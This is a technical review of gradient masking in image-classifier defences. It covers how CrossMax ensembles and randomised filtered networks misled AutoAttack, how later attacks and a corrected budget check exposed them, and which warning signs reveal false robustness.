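Car's score has a gradient, but it is misleading. After step 2, the score equals the middle layer's −4 minus the early layer's −1. The late layer has no effect, and raising car's value in the early layer, where it is highest, lowers the score. Suppose a change to the picture, made at the full budget, would raise car relative to dog by 6 in the early layer, 5 in the middle layer and 4 in the late layer. Every layer moves towards "car", yet car's CrossMax score starts to fall, at a rate of 5 − 6 = −1, so a gradient attack makes the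 opposite change.

| Change, as a share of the budget | Dog, CrossMax | Car, CrossMax | Car's average lead over dog, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (where the gradient leads) | 0 | −2 | −9.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | −4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The attack raises car's score from −3 to −2 before using up its budget, and the picture is still classified as a dog. In the other direction, the early layer soon ranks car first, car's score starts to rise, and car wins by 0 to −1 at the full budget. An attacker who follows the plain average of the raw scores takes this second direction from the start, and the resulting picture also fools CrossMax.

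In this example, a random starting point could also get the attacker past the misleading region. Such regions are harder to escape in the full defence because it has more layers and classes, and because fresh noise on each query can change which layers determine a class's score.

### Why the defence was convincing

Ensemble Everything Everywhere reported plausible results from the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, whereas many of the defences that failed in 2018 had obvious weaknesses in their evaluations. Its strongest model, which combined three self-ensembles, had 90.20% clean accuracy and 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That would have placed it third on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the leading model had 73.71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 48.16%, compared with 42.67% for the leading model.

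This defence needed only a few epochs of ordinary training on an existing network, whereas the leading models depended on long adversarial training. In *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Fort wrote that the defence matched or beat the best results with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Adding some adversarial training raised the reported figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. That training used single-step FGSM, which can cause gradient masking.

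The leaderboard comparisons were less reliable than they looked. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so chance could move the 71.88% result by about eight points either way. The CIFAR-100 record of 48.16% also depends on how the evaluator counts mistakes, as DiffPure's figures did. It appears to come from feeding the finished adversarial images back to the network, which then draws new noise. During the attack, accuracy had fallen to 37.32%, below the leaderboard's top figure.

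Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average, which reduced a CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. But the simplified model still had its random noise and both subtractions, so its gradients may also have been poor. A transfer attack from a simplified model to the full one would have been a more informative test.

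### Pictures that resemble the target class

The most persuasive evidence was visual. Following the gradient of an ordinary network changes an image in ways that look like noise, but attacks on this defence produced recognisable objects or scenery. One divided a pear into two apples, and another turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Taking 400 gradient steps from a plain grey square towards a class such as "apple" produced a recognisable apple, which an ordinary network and a leading adversarially trained one also labelled as an apple.

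Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned and first noticed them in adversarially trained networks. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them under randomised smoothing, which suggested that robust models tend to have aligned gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the converse, that a model whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust. This is plausible because a gradient that can be used to draw an apple seems informative enough to guide an attack.

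There was already evidence against the idea that interpretable gradients imply robustness. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues trained networks against very small perturbations and got interpretable gradients without high robustness.

The best evidence in its favour comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any adversarial examples. One of their methods pushed each gradient towards a picture of the target class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 kept between 7.51% and 23.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, depending on the method, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 37.59% after adversarial training. Alignment therefore helps, but not reliably, since with a vision transformer the best method gave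 22.1% and the three simpler ones about 0.2%.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that makes the gap easier to understand. They picture natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A change along the surface turns one natural image into another, while a change off it adds something like static. A model's gradient looks meaningful if little of it points off the surface, which they measure as

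‖∇f − ∇ₒₙf‖² / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇ₒₙf is the part of the gradient along the surface. They prove that, for very small random noise, this ratio equals the share of the model's sensitivity that comes from off-surface changes.

The ratio does not measure the size of the gradient. Suppose two models both classify a picture correctly by a margin of 1, and their gradients point in the same recognisable direction, but one gradient is ten times as steep. Both models have the same ratio, but the steeper one misclassifies the picture after a change one-tenth as large. The theorem also concerns average sensitivity to random noise, while an attacker looks for the worst change within a size limit.

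Training on noisy pictures can also produce aligned gradients, and this defence trains on very noisy ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked undefended ImageNet classifiers, adding noise and random shifts and building the perturbation from many resolutions at once. These attacks again produced recognisable pictures, so noise and multiple resolutions can make an attack look meaningful even when the network is not robust.

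The demonstrations also let each colour value in the pear and the cloud change by up to 128/255, 16 times the limit of 8/255 in the robustness tests. A gradient can be a good guide over that distance and still fail to lead an attack to the small changes within 8/255 that cause a mistake.

### The corrected attack, step by step

Zhang and Nikolić wrote *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* with co-authors including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences. They argued that the defence's randomness and CrossMax both mask the gradient. The paper's revised version, published in February 2025, gives results for attacks that stay within 8/255. The model had 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

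| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0 |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5 |
| The same, after further tuning | 11.3 |
| Best of two attacks on each picture | 10.9 |

Removing CrossMax from the gradient calculation made the largest difference, 21.4 points. The earlier check for masking had not included this transfer attack. Its success is consistent with the small example, where the attacker could find the right direction from the average of the raw scores. Averaging over the randomness added only about five points at that stage.

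For the last row, the team also ran an attack based on APGD and counted a picture as correctly classified only if the model got it right under both attacks. The second attack barely lowered the accuracy further, which suggests that both caused mistakes on nearly the same pictures.

On CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 64.1%, robust accuracy fell from about 48% under AutoAttack to 13.6%. All of these figures are averages over ten runs on 100 test images. The standard deviation between runs was 2.4 points for the final CIFAR-10 result and 1.4 for CIFAR-100. Using a different set of 100 images could also move the CIFAR-10 figure by about six points either way, which is far too little to support the original claim.

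### The bug in the first version

The first version, from November 2024, had reported much lower accuracies of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025) describes how he found the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He wrote his own version of the attack, with strict checks on the size of the perturbation, and could not reproduce the results. He then read the team's code.

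The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly clipped every colour value to within 8/255 of the round's starting picture. But the code started each new round from the altered picture that the last one had produced and treated that picture as the original, so each round could add up to another 8/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255.

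So a colour value of 100 that should have stayed between 92 and 108 could end up anywhere from 0 to 255. An attacker with that much freedom can replace most of the picture, and any classifier will fail. One example in Fort's note, with changes of up to 83/255, is visibly distorted.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness only if the attack stays within the perturbation budget. This attack exceeded the budget of 8/255, so the accuracy it measured was not an upper bound on robustness within that budget.

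Jie Zhang, the paper's first author, confirmed the problem by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The team then split its evaluation into two scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the adversarial images. The second loads them, checks that no pixel value differs from the unmodified test image by more than 8/255, and classifies them with the original defended model.

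The second script doesn't depend on how the attack works. It would have caught this bug because it measures every change from the original input instead of from the attack's record of it. It also catches attacks that fool a simplified model but not the real defence, which is particularly useful here because the strongest attack computes its gradients without CrossMax. The revised paper acknowledges Fort for finding the bug.

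### What survived

The critique was right in its central claim that AutoAttack had overestimated the defence's robustness. Using attacks that stayed within the budget, the team showed that the overestimate was about 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. However, the critique was wrong to claim that the defence had almost no robustness.

The defence keeps some robustness without adversarial training, at a budget where an ordinary network keeps almost none. The effect is real but modest. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network from 2017 kept 47% at nearly the same budget.

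Fort argues that the defence deserves a higher figure. The team had tested a model based on his public demonstration code, and he built a stronger one that uses all 54 layers of ResNet-152. It kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his attacks, which stayed within the budget. His result doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the models differ. But he calls it preliminary, and it is less than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan first reported.

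He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the model. In a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two pictures that had fooled his model within the 8/255 limit. Given a short list of classes, most people made the same mistakes as the model, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. If a perturbation changes what a picture shows, the model is arguably right to change its answer.

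Two pictures are too few to tell how often this happens, and a short list of options makes such mistakes more likely, especially with pictures only 32 pixels wide. It probably doesn't explain most of the drop on CIFAR-10, because the leading adversarially trained network still gave the original label to 73.71% of pictures under AutoAttack at the same budget.

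## A differentiable filter that defeated AutoAttack

Ensemble Everything Everywhere combined random noise, several resolutions and an unusual voting rule, and AutoAttack overestimated its CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 51 points. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced a larger error with a much simpler defence in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small image filter in front of each of three networks and chose one of the three at random for every query. One such model kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's attacks but only 18.2% under an attack that ignored the filters.

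### Four attacks with nothing to tune

By 2020, it was hard to judge a new defence without an independent test, because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often evaluated their own defences badly. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein thought this was because researchers had to tune the attacks by hand for each new defence. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they proposed running the same four attacks, with the same settings, on every model.

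Two of the four are versions of APGD. In ordinary PGD, the evaluator picks a fixed step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and shortens it when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch explores the permitted region, and the later ones refine the result. At each check, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it returns to the best picture found so far.

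APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where PGD worked best with very large steps.

One version of APGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, instead of raising the loss as far as the budget allows. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat, estimates its position from the gradients of the logits, and moves the picture towards it. Croce and Hein wrote that FAB seemed to work even on models with masked gradients.

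Square, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches of the picture and keeps a change only if the model's scores move closer to a mistake. It stops after 5,000 queries.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows why this matters, with results for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network and the three CIFAR-10 models on which individual attacks performed worst. The figures are percentages, with ε set to 8/255 or 0.031.

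| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained network | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Cross-entropy fails | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Square fails | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| FAB fails | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The last model is the one whose accuracy fell again, to 7.40%, when Square ran with 30 restarts. FAB had caused no mistakes on it, so there was already evidence that FAB could fail completely.

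AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper for 48 of 49 models without randomness, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and randomised models

RobustBench made AutoAttack its standard test. By 2022 its leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Each entry gives the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which can come from another attack. RobustBench does not accept randomised models.

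Researchers can still run AutoAttack on a randomised model. Croce and Hein adapted it by averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step and 20 queries for each of Square's comparisons. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that slight random variation can undo the misclassification. AutoAttack's built-in version for randomised models contains only APGD with averaged gradients. If AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning that suggests this version, but Boytsov and colleagues describe the warning as easy to miss.

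Square was already weak against randomness in 2020. One randomised network with a clean accuracy of 82.39% kept 78.61% accuracy under Square and 48.81% under APGD. AutoAttack therefore relied on its gradient-based attacks when a model was randomised, and often on Square when a model masked its gradients, so a randomised model that also masked its gradients could defeat it.

### A filter that barely changes the picture

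Boytsov and colleagues used DnCNN, a small convolutional network designed to remove noise from pictures. It has a skip connection, which carries the picture past the network's layers and combines it with their output. The layers only have to compute a correction r:

f(x) = x + r(x)

For an image with a single value, the derivative of f is 1 + r′(x). If r changes slowly, the derivative is close to 1 and the gradient passes through almost unchanged. Deep networks often use skip connections to help gradients get through. The filter contains no rounding, random step or long loop, so there was no obvious reason to expect obfuscated gradients.

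The researchers placed the filter in front of a trained classifier and kept the classifier's weights fixed. They trained the filter on adversarial examples from PGD for one epoch or less, with a learning rate of around one millionth. Adversarial training of a whole network usually takes dozens of epochs. Boytsov and Condessa had used an earlier, more complex version of this recipe, with extra losses for denoising, in a 2021 workshop paper written with others.

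The filter left pictures and clean accuracy nearly unchanged. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of some filtered models. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. The budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | No attack | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square | Zero-order PGD | PGD bypassing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
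| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 62 | 0 |

Without the filter, PGD reduced the accuracy of each of these classifiers to 1% or less. The tests used 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet, so the uncertainty is up to 6 percentage points for CIFAR and 9 for ImageNet, far too small to explain the difference. The recipe also worked on every other classifier the researchers tried.

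Zero-order PGD follows the same steps as PGD but estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. For one colour value xᵢ, the attacker raises and lowers it by a small amount h and compares the losses:

slope ≈ (L(xᵢ + h) − L(xᵢ − h)) / 2h

Repeating this for every value takes thousands of queries per step. To save time, the researchers shifted several values together, using random groups of five pixels for CIFAR and of five 8 × 8 squares for ImageNet. They ran only ten steps. The coarse grouping probably explains the weak results on ImageNet, since the attack left even the unfiltered vision transformer with 60% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the filtered ResNet-18's accuracy to 5%, while PGD, which uses exact gradients, left it at 88%.

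The last column shows results for the adaptive attack, a variant of BPDA that leaves the filter out of the gradient calculation. Ten steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 1% or less.

The full AutoAttack suite still worked on these models. APGD and FAB missed most of the adversarial examples, but Square found nearly all of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Running the full suite would have shown that the filter added almost no robustness.

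### Choosing among three models at random

The second step was to build three filtered models and pick one at random for each prediction or gradient. With three ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the filter blocked one kind of attack and the random choice blocked the other, as these percentages show.

| Model | PGD | Square | Zero-order PGD | PGD bypassing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0 | 1 | 3 | not tested |
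| One classifier with a filter | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Three classifiers, random choice | 2 | 76 | 66 | not tested |
| Three with filters, random choice | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

Square and zero-order PGD both work by comparing scores, and choosing a model at random for each query makes those comparisons unreliable. Suppose the three models give the correct class probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, and a useful change to the picture lowers each by 0.01. A third of the time, the queries before and after the change reach the same model, and the attacker sees the improvement. Otherwise, the difference between the models outweighs the effect of the change, and the score rises as often as it falls. The attacker therefore rejects a useful change a third of the time and accepts a harmful one just as often.

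Averaging many queries would reduce this noise, but Boytsov and colleagues do not mention doing so. Their results for Square may therefore overstate the ensembles' robustness to that attack.

Under APGD with averaged gradients followed by Square, the best filtered ensembles kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet. At the time, the best RobustBench models trained without extra data had 66.6%, 36.9% and 59.6%. The adaptive attack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to 5% or less.

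### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

The largest error came when Boytsov and colleagues put the filter in front of classifiers that had already been adversarially trained. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The training budget is the one used in the classifiers' adversarial training. In the last column, the attacker ran APGD on the classifier without its filter and used the resulting images against the full model.

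| Model | Training budget | No attack | After gradient attacks | After Square as well | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with filter | 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 ± 4.3 | 15.2 ± 3.2 |
| One, with filter | 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 ± 4.4 | 32.6 ± 4.1 |
| One, with filter | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 ± 4.3 | 43.6 ± 4.4 |
| Three, random choice | 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 ± 2.5 | 18.2 ± 3.6 |
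| Three, random choice | 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 4.3 |
| Three, random choice | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 ± 3.5 | 45.2 ± 4.4 |

In the first row, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 92.6%, APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 92.4%, and FAB lowered it no further. Square then lowered it by 51 points. In the fourth row, where the model was random, Square lowered accuracy by less than two points.

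Boytsov and colleagues label their confidence intervals as 99%, but for 500 images their widths match 95% intervals. At 99%, the two headline results would be about 90.8 ± 3.3% and 18.2 ± 4.4%. These results are about 73 points apart, so the label doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Which uses of AutoAttack fail

The version of AutoAttack that the warning recommends fails worst. It contains only gradient attacks, so an evaluator who followed the advice would have measured 92.4% for the model in the fourth row. Adding Square lowers the figure only to 90.8%.

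Randomness alone does not cause this failure. Boytsov and colleagues also built unfiltered ensembles from three different kinds of network, each adversarially trained. Under PGD without averaging, the ensembles kept 64% to 67% accuracy, while the individual networks averaged only 30% to 52%. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles to between 29% and 47%, slightly below those averages. The researchers take this as evidence that AutoAttack can work well on randomised ensembles. The ensembles' true accuracy under attack could still be lower, since Dbouk and Shanbhag found that attacks based on average gradients can miss adversarial examples for such models.

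The standard suite also overestimated the accuracy of the three single models in the table, which use no randomness, by at least 17 to 26 points. RobustBench's ban on randomised models would not exclude them. None would have topped the leaderboard, but the errors are large enough to change a ranking.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had already noted in passing that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several models that had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks. Boytsov and colleagues write that they had applied AutoAttack to randomised defences without knowing that it could fail.

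### Whether the ensembles have any practical use

In the journal version, Boytsov et al. (2025) state that their main aim was to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack, not to propose a defence. They still end by discussing whether randomised ensembling could be a practical defence.

The measurements support a limited case for using a random ensemble. An attacker who can only query the model may find the ensemble hard to attack, and the defender still runs just one network per query. The filters add nothing to this protection on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18 ensemble kept 76% accuracy under the Square attack without them and 74% with them.

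On ImageNet, the ensemble's accuracy under the Square attack was 2% without filters and 48% with them. The unfiltered ResNet-18 ensemble scored the same as a single ResNet-18 in every test, so its three members may have been copies of one network. If so, three filters that barely alter the picture were enough on their own to disrupt Square.

This protection depends on the attacker having no similar model, but many developers build on networks that anyone can download. The transfer attack needs only the unfiltered classifiers, so keeping the filters secret would not stop it. Resubmitting the same picture also helps the attacker, as it does against other randomised defences.

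### What remains unexplained

There is strong evidence that the filter masks gradients. Accuracy under gradient attacks did not reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount. Zero-order PGD was also stronger than ordinary PGD on filtered models, but weaker on adversarially trained networks without filters. On one such ResNet-18, accuracy was 53% under zero-order PGD and 42% under ordinary PGD.

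It is less clear how the filter does this. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of filtered ResNet-152 models and found no infinite or undefined values. The gradients had not vanished either, since only 10% to 30% of their entries were smaller than 0.01, much as in an unfiltered network. But the most extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than without the filter.

A filter can change a picture very little and still have a misleading gradient. For example, a filter might add r(x) = −0.001 · sin(3000x) to each colour value x. This changes the value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. But at x = 0 the filter's slope is 1 − 3 = −2, which has the wrong sign. Comparing outputs 0.03 above and below that point gives a slope of about 0.97, which is nearly right. Such ripples would fit the large gradient values and the success of zero-order PGD,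 but the 2024 preprint does not test for them.

The training method may encourage this effect, because the classifier's weights are fixed and a filter that barely changes the picture can do little to make the model robust. The filter can still lower its training loss by causing PGD to find weaker adversarial examples, much as training with FGSM can produce networks on which that single-step attack fails. Boytsov and colleagues knew of only one earlier case in which training alone made a fully differentiable convolutional network more resistant to PGD, and only on MNIST. But Schwinn and colleagues had reported something similar in 2020 for networks trained with randomised FGSM.

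Neither idea explains why adversarial training of the classifier strengthened the masking. On CIFAR-10, APGD and FAB lowered the accuracy of single filtered models by 12 to 30 points when the classifier had ordinary training, but by less than 3 points when it had adversarial training.

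## What the cases share, and which warning signs reveal masking

In all eight cases, one attack missed adversarial examples that another attack then found within the same limit or a smaller one. The table gives one result from each case. The datasets and budgets differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The figures for distillation are the share of attacks that failed.

| Case | What happened to the gradient | Designed or accidental | What exposed it | Accuracy before and after (%) |
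|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Rounded to zero in the softmax | Accidental | Dividing the logits by the temperature | 99.55 → 3.6 |
| Ballot classifier (ResNet-20, 64/255) | Rounded to zero in the softmax | Accidental, with no defence | A loss on the raw logits | 64.5 → 0 |
| Single-step adversarial training | Pointed the wrong way close to each picture | Accidental, learned in training | An attack with several steps | 86.7 → 0 |
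| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Zero or undefined | Follows from the design | BPDA | 80 → 30 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changed with every query | Follows from the design | EOT | 32.8 → 0 |
| DiffPure | Hard to compute accurately through about 100 steps | Follows from the design | Exact gradients, averaged over random draws | 70.64 → 42.75 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Misdirected by noise and by the voting rule | Follows from the design | An attack on a copy without the voting rule | 61.8 → 10.9 |
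| Three networks with differentiable filters | Misleading, and different on every query | Learned in training, plus a random choice by design | An attack on the networks without their filters | 90.8 → 18.2 |

Few of these designers set out to break the gradient. The clearest exception is the work on image transformations, whose designers argued that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable. A designer's intentions are therefore poor evidence that a defence leaves its gradients intact.

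The successful attacks differed only slightly from the failed ones. Two used a different loss, one took more steps, and the other five computed the gradient differently. An evaluator who suspects masking therefore has to test the attack as well as the model.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest masking. In each, the measured results contradict something that should be true of any model, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples.

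A one-step attack such as FGSM should not beat an iterative one such as PGD, because an iterative attack can correct its direction after every step. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably become stuck. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation on each input before classifying it. In the original evaluation of one of them, FGSM was often stronger than PGD. A better attack lowered that defence's robust accuracy from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

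A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because an attacker who has the weights can still run any black-box attack. This comparison can miss masking that also weakens the black-box attack. Another of the nine defences alters each picture to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. This leaves the decision boundary where it was but flattens the scores that an attack such as Square relies on. The defence's designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with the defence and without it.

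An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class.

If random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, that is strong evidence of masking. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Finding no adversarial examples this way is only weak evidence against masking, because random sampling can easily miss them. In the linear model described earlier, with 3,072 inputs, following the gradient shifts the total by 9.5, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.17. If a shift of 1 changes the model's answer, the gradient attack needs only about a tenth of its budget to cause a mistake, while 100,000 random samples have about a 0.03% chance of including one.

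Finally, a larger budget should make the attack more successful, since it permits every change that a smaller one does. Accuracy that levels off well above zero as the budget grows is suspicious, and accuracy that rises proves that the attack missed adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking. The signs can also have other causes, such as a bug, too few steps or a badly chosen objective. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked a spiking object detector, a network whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, while a stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, lowered it only to 0.056. Although this looks like masking, APGD was better at reducing the detector's confidence, which was the objective of both attacks, and it removed 89% of the detections, compared with 29%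 for PGD. Kang and Baek conclude that the gradients are informative. The accuracy scores under the two attacks also differ by less than the variation of up to 0.03 that they saw between runs on unaltered images, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Which signs appeared in which case

The next table shows which of the five signs appeared under the attacks that overestimated each model's robustness. A dash means the evaluations described in earlier sections did not test for that sign, and an asterisk marks an inference from other results.

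| Case | One-step beats iterative | Black-box or transfer beats white-box | Unlimited attack falls short of 100% | Random sampling succeeds | Larger budget does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | – | Yes | Yes* | – | Yes* |
| Ballot classifiers | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Single-step adversarial training | No | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Thermometer encoding | – | Yes | – | – | – |
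| Randomised defences | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Purification | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | – | Yes | No | – | No* |
| Differentiable filter | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Both inferences for distillation follow from its zero gradients, which stop a cross-entropy attack at any budget. The inference for Ensemble Everything Everywhere follows from the success of attacks with very large budgets.

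The second sign is the most reliable in this group, as it appeared in all six cases that had a suitable comparison. Two of those comparisons used a simplified copy of the defended network, so they were transfer attacks but not strictly black-box ones. The unlimited attack is a less reliable test, because it succeeded on two models that did mask their gradients. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) point out that its success on Ensemble Everything Everywhere helped persuade people that the defence worked. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, was originally titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*.

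The original tests of thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning and Defense-GAN each showed one of these signs, but the designers did not treat it as a warning.

Single-step adversarial training produces the opposite of the first sign, since PGD attacks succeed far more often than FGSM attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* therefore also treats a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones as suspicious. In that paper's tests, the fifth sign was clear in a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when the attack's budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

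### Masking as a side effect of private training

The signs can also expose masking in models not designed to resist attacks. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied networks trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. During training, the method caps the length of each example's weight gradient at C, then adds random noise whose size depends on C and on a noise level σ. An earlier study had reported that some settings also made networks more robust.

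Boenisch and colleagues tested this on MNIST. Against two versions of a small network, trained with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. They then used the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original using only the predicted labels. Within an ℓ2 distance of 1, it fooled the two networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images, compared with 19.1% for the same network after ordinary training. The settings that made PGD stall produced some of the most vulnerable networks in the study. PGD did not plateau against a second architecture, LeNet, so the effect depends on the architecture as well as the privacy settings.

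They also deliberately chose three settings that caused masking. In the resulting networks, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. The boundary attack did at least as well as PGD, and beyond a certain point PGD gained nothing from more steps or a larger budget.

However, an attack with no limit on the perturbation can evidently succeed on every image and still make larger changes than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner's unlimited attack fooled the masked networks on every image, at distances of 1.34 to 1.82, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. These larger distances are not good evidence that masking made the networks more robust, because the boundary attack fooled them on 81% to 95% of images within a distance of 1.

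### Measuring the loss surface

The five signs compare the results of attacks. Other tests examine the loss around a picture directly, which can show why an attack fails.

The simplest check is to follow the gradient away from a picture and plot the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* finds three typical shapes for this curve. In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high. In a robust network, it rises slowly. In a network with masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the picture and then drops, so an attack that takes one long step ends up in a region of low loss.

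Zhang and colleagues plotted two directions for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, one towards a known adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. With the defence's randomness switched on, spikes covered the surface. When they fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum. Averaging over many draws produced a more stable surface with small spikes. The plots separated the effect of the randomness from that of the rest of the model. But they show only two directions out of 3,072, and choosing a useful one may require an adversarial example the evaluator has not yet found.

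A numerical check compares the slope from backpropagation with one measured from the model's outputs, as in zero-order PGD. The two should nearly agree over very small distances, unless rounding interferes or the gradient code is wrong. If they agree there but differ over distances close to the budget, the gradient is correct but a poor guide for the attacker, as with the rippled filter described earlier. For a randomised defence, the evaluator has to use the same random draw for both slopes.

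This check can catch masking in defences that contain no obviously broken step. Guesmi and Shafique argue that DRIFT avoids false robustness partly because its filters are fully differentiable. But the filters that defeated AutoAttack were differentiable too, and like DRIFT's, they add a small learned correction to the picture before it reaches a classifier with fixed weights. One difference favours DRIFT, which generates its adversarial training examples from the classifier alone, so its filters cannot lower their training loss by weakening the attack.

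A further test asks whether an attack has finished. The first-order stationarity condition for an ℓ∞ attack that has reached the picture x′ is

c(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where g is the loss gradient at x′ and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. The result is the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts for any further move within the budget. A value near zero means that the attack has nowhere better to go, as far as the gradient can tell.

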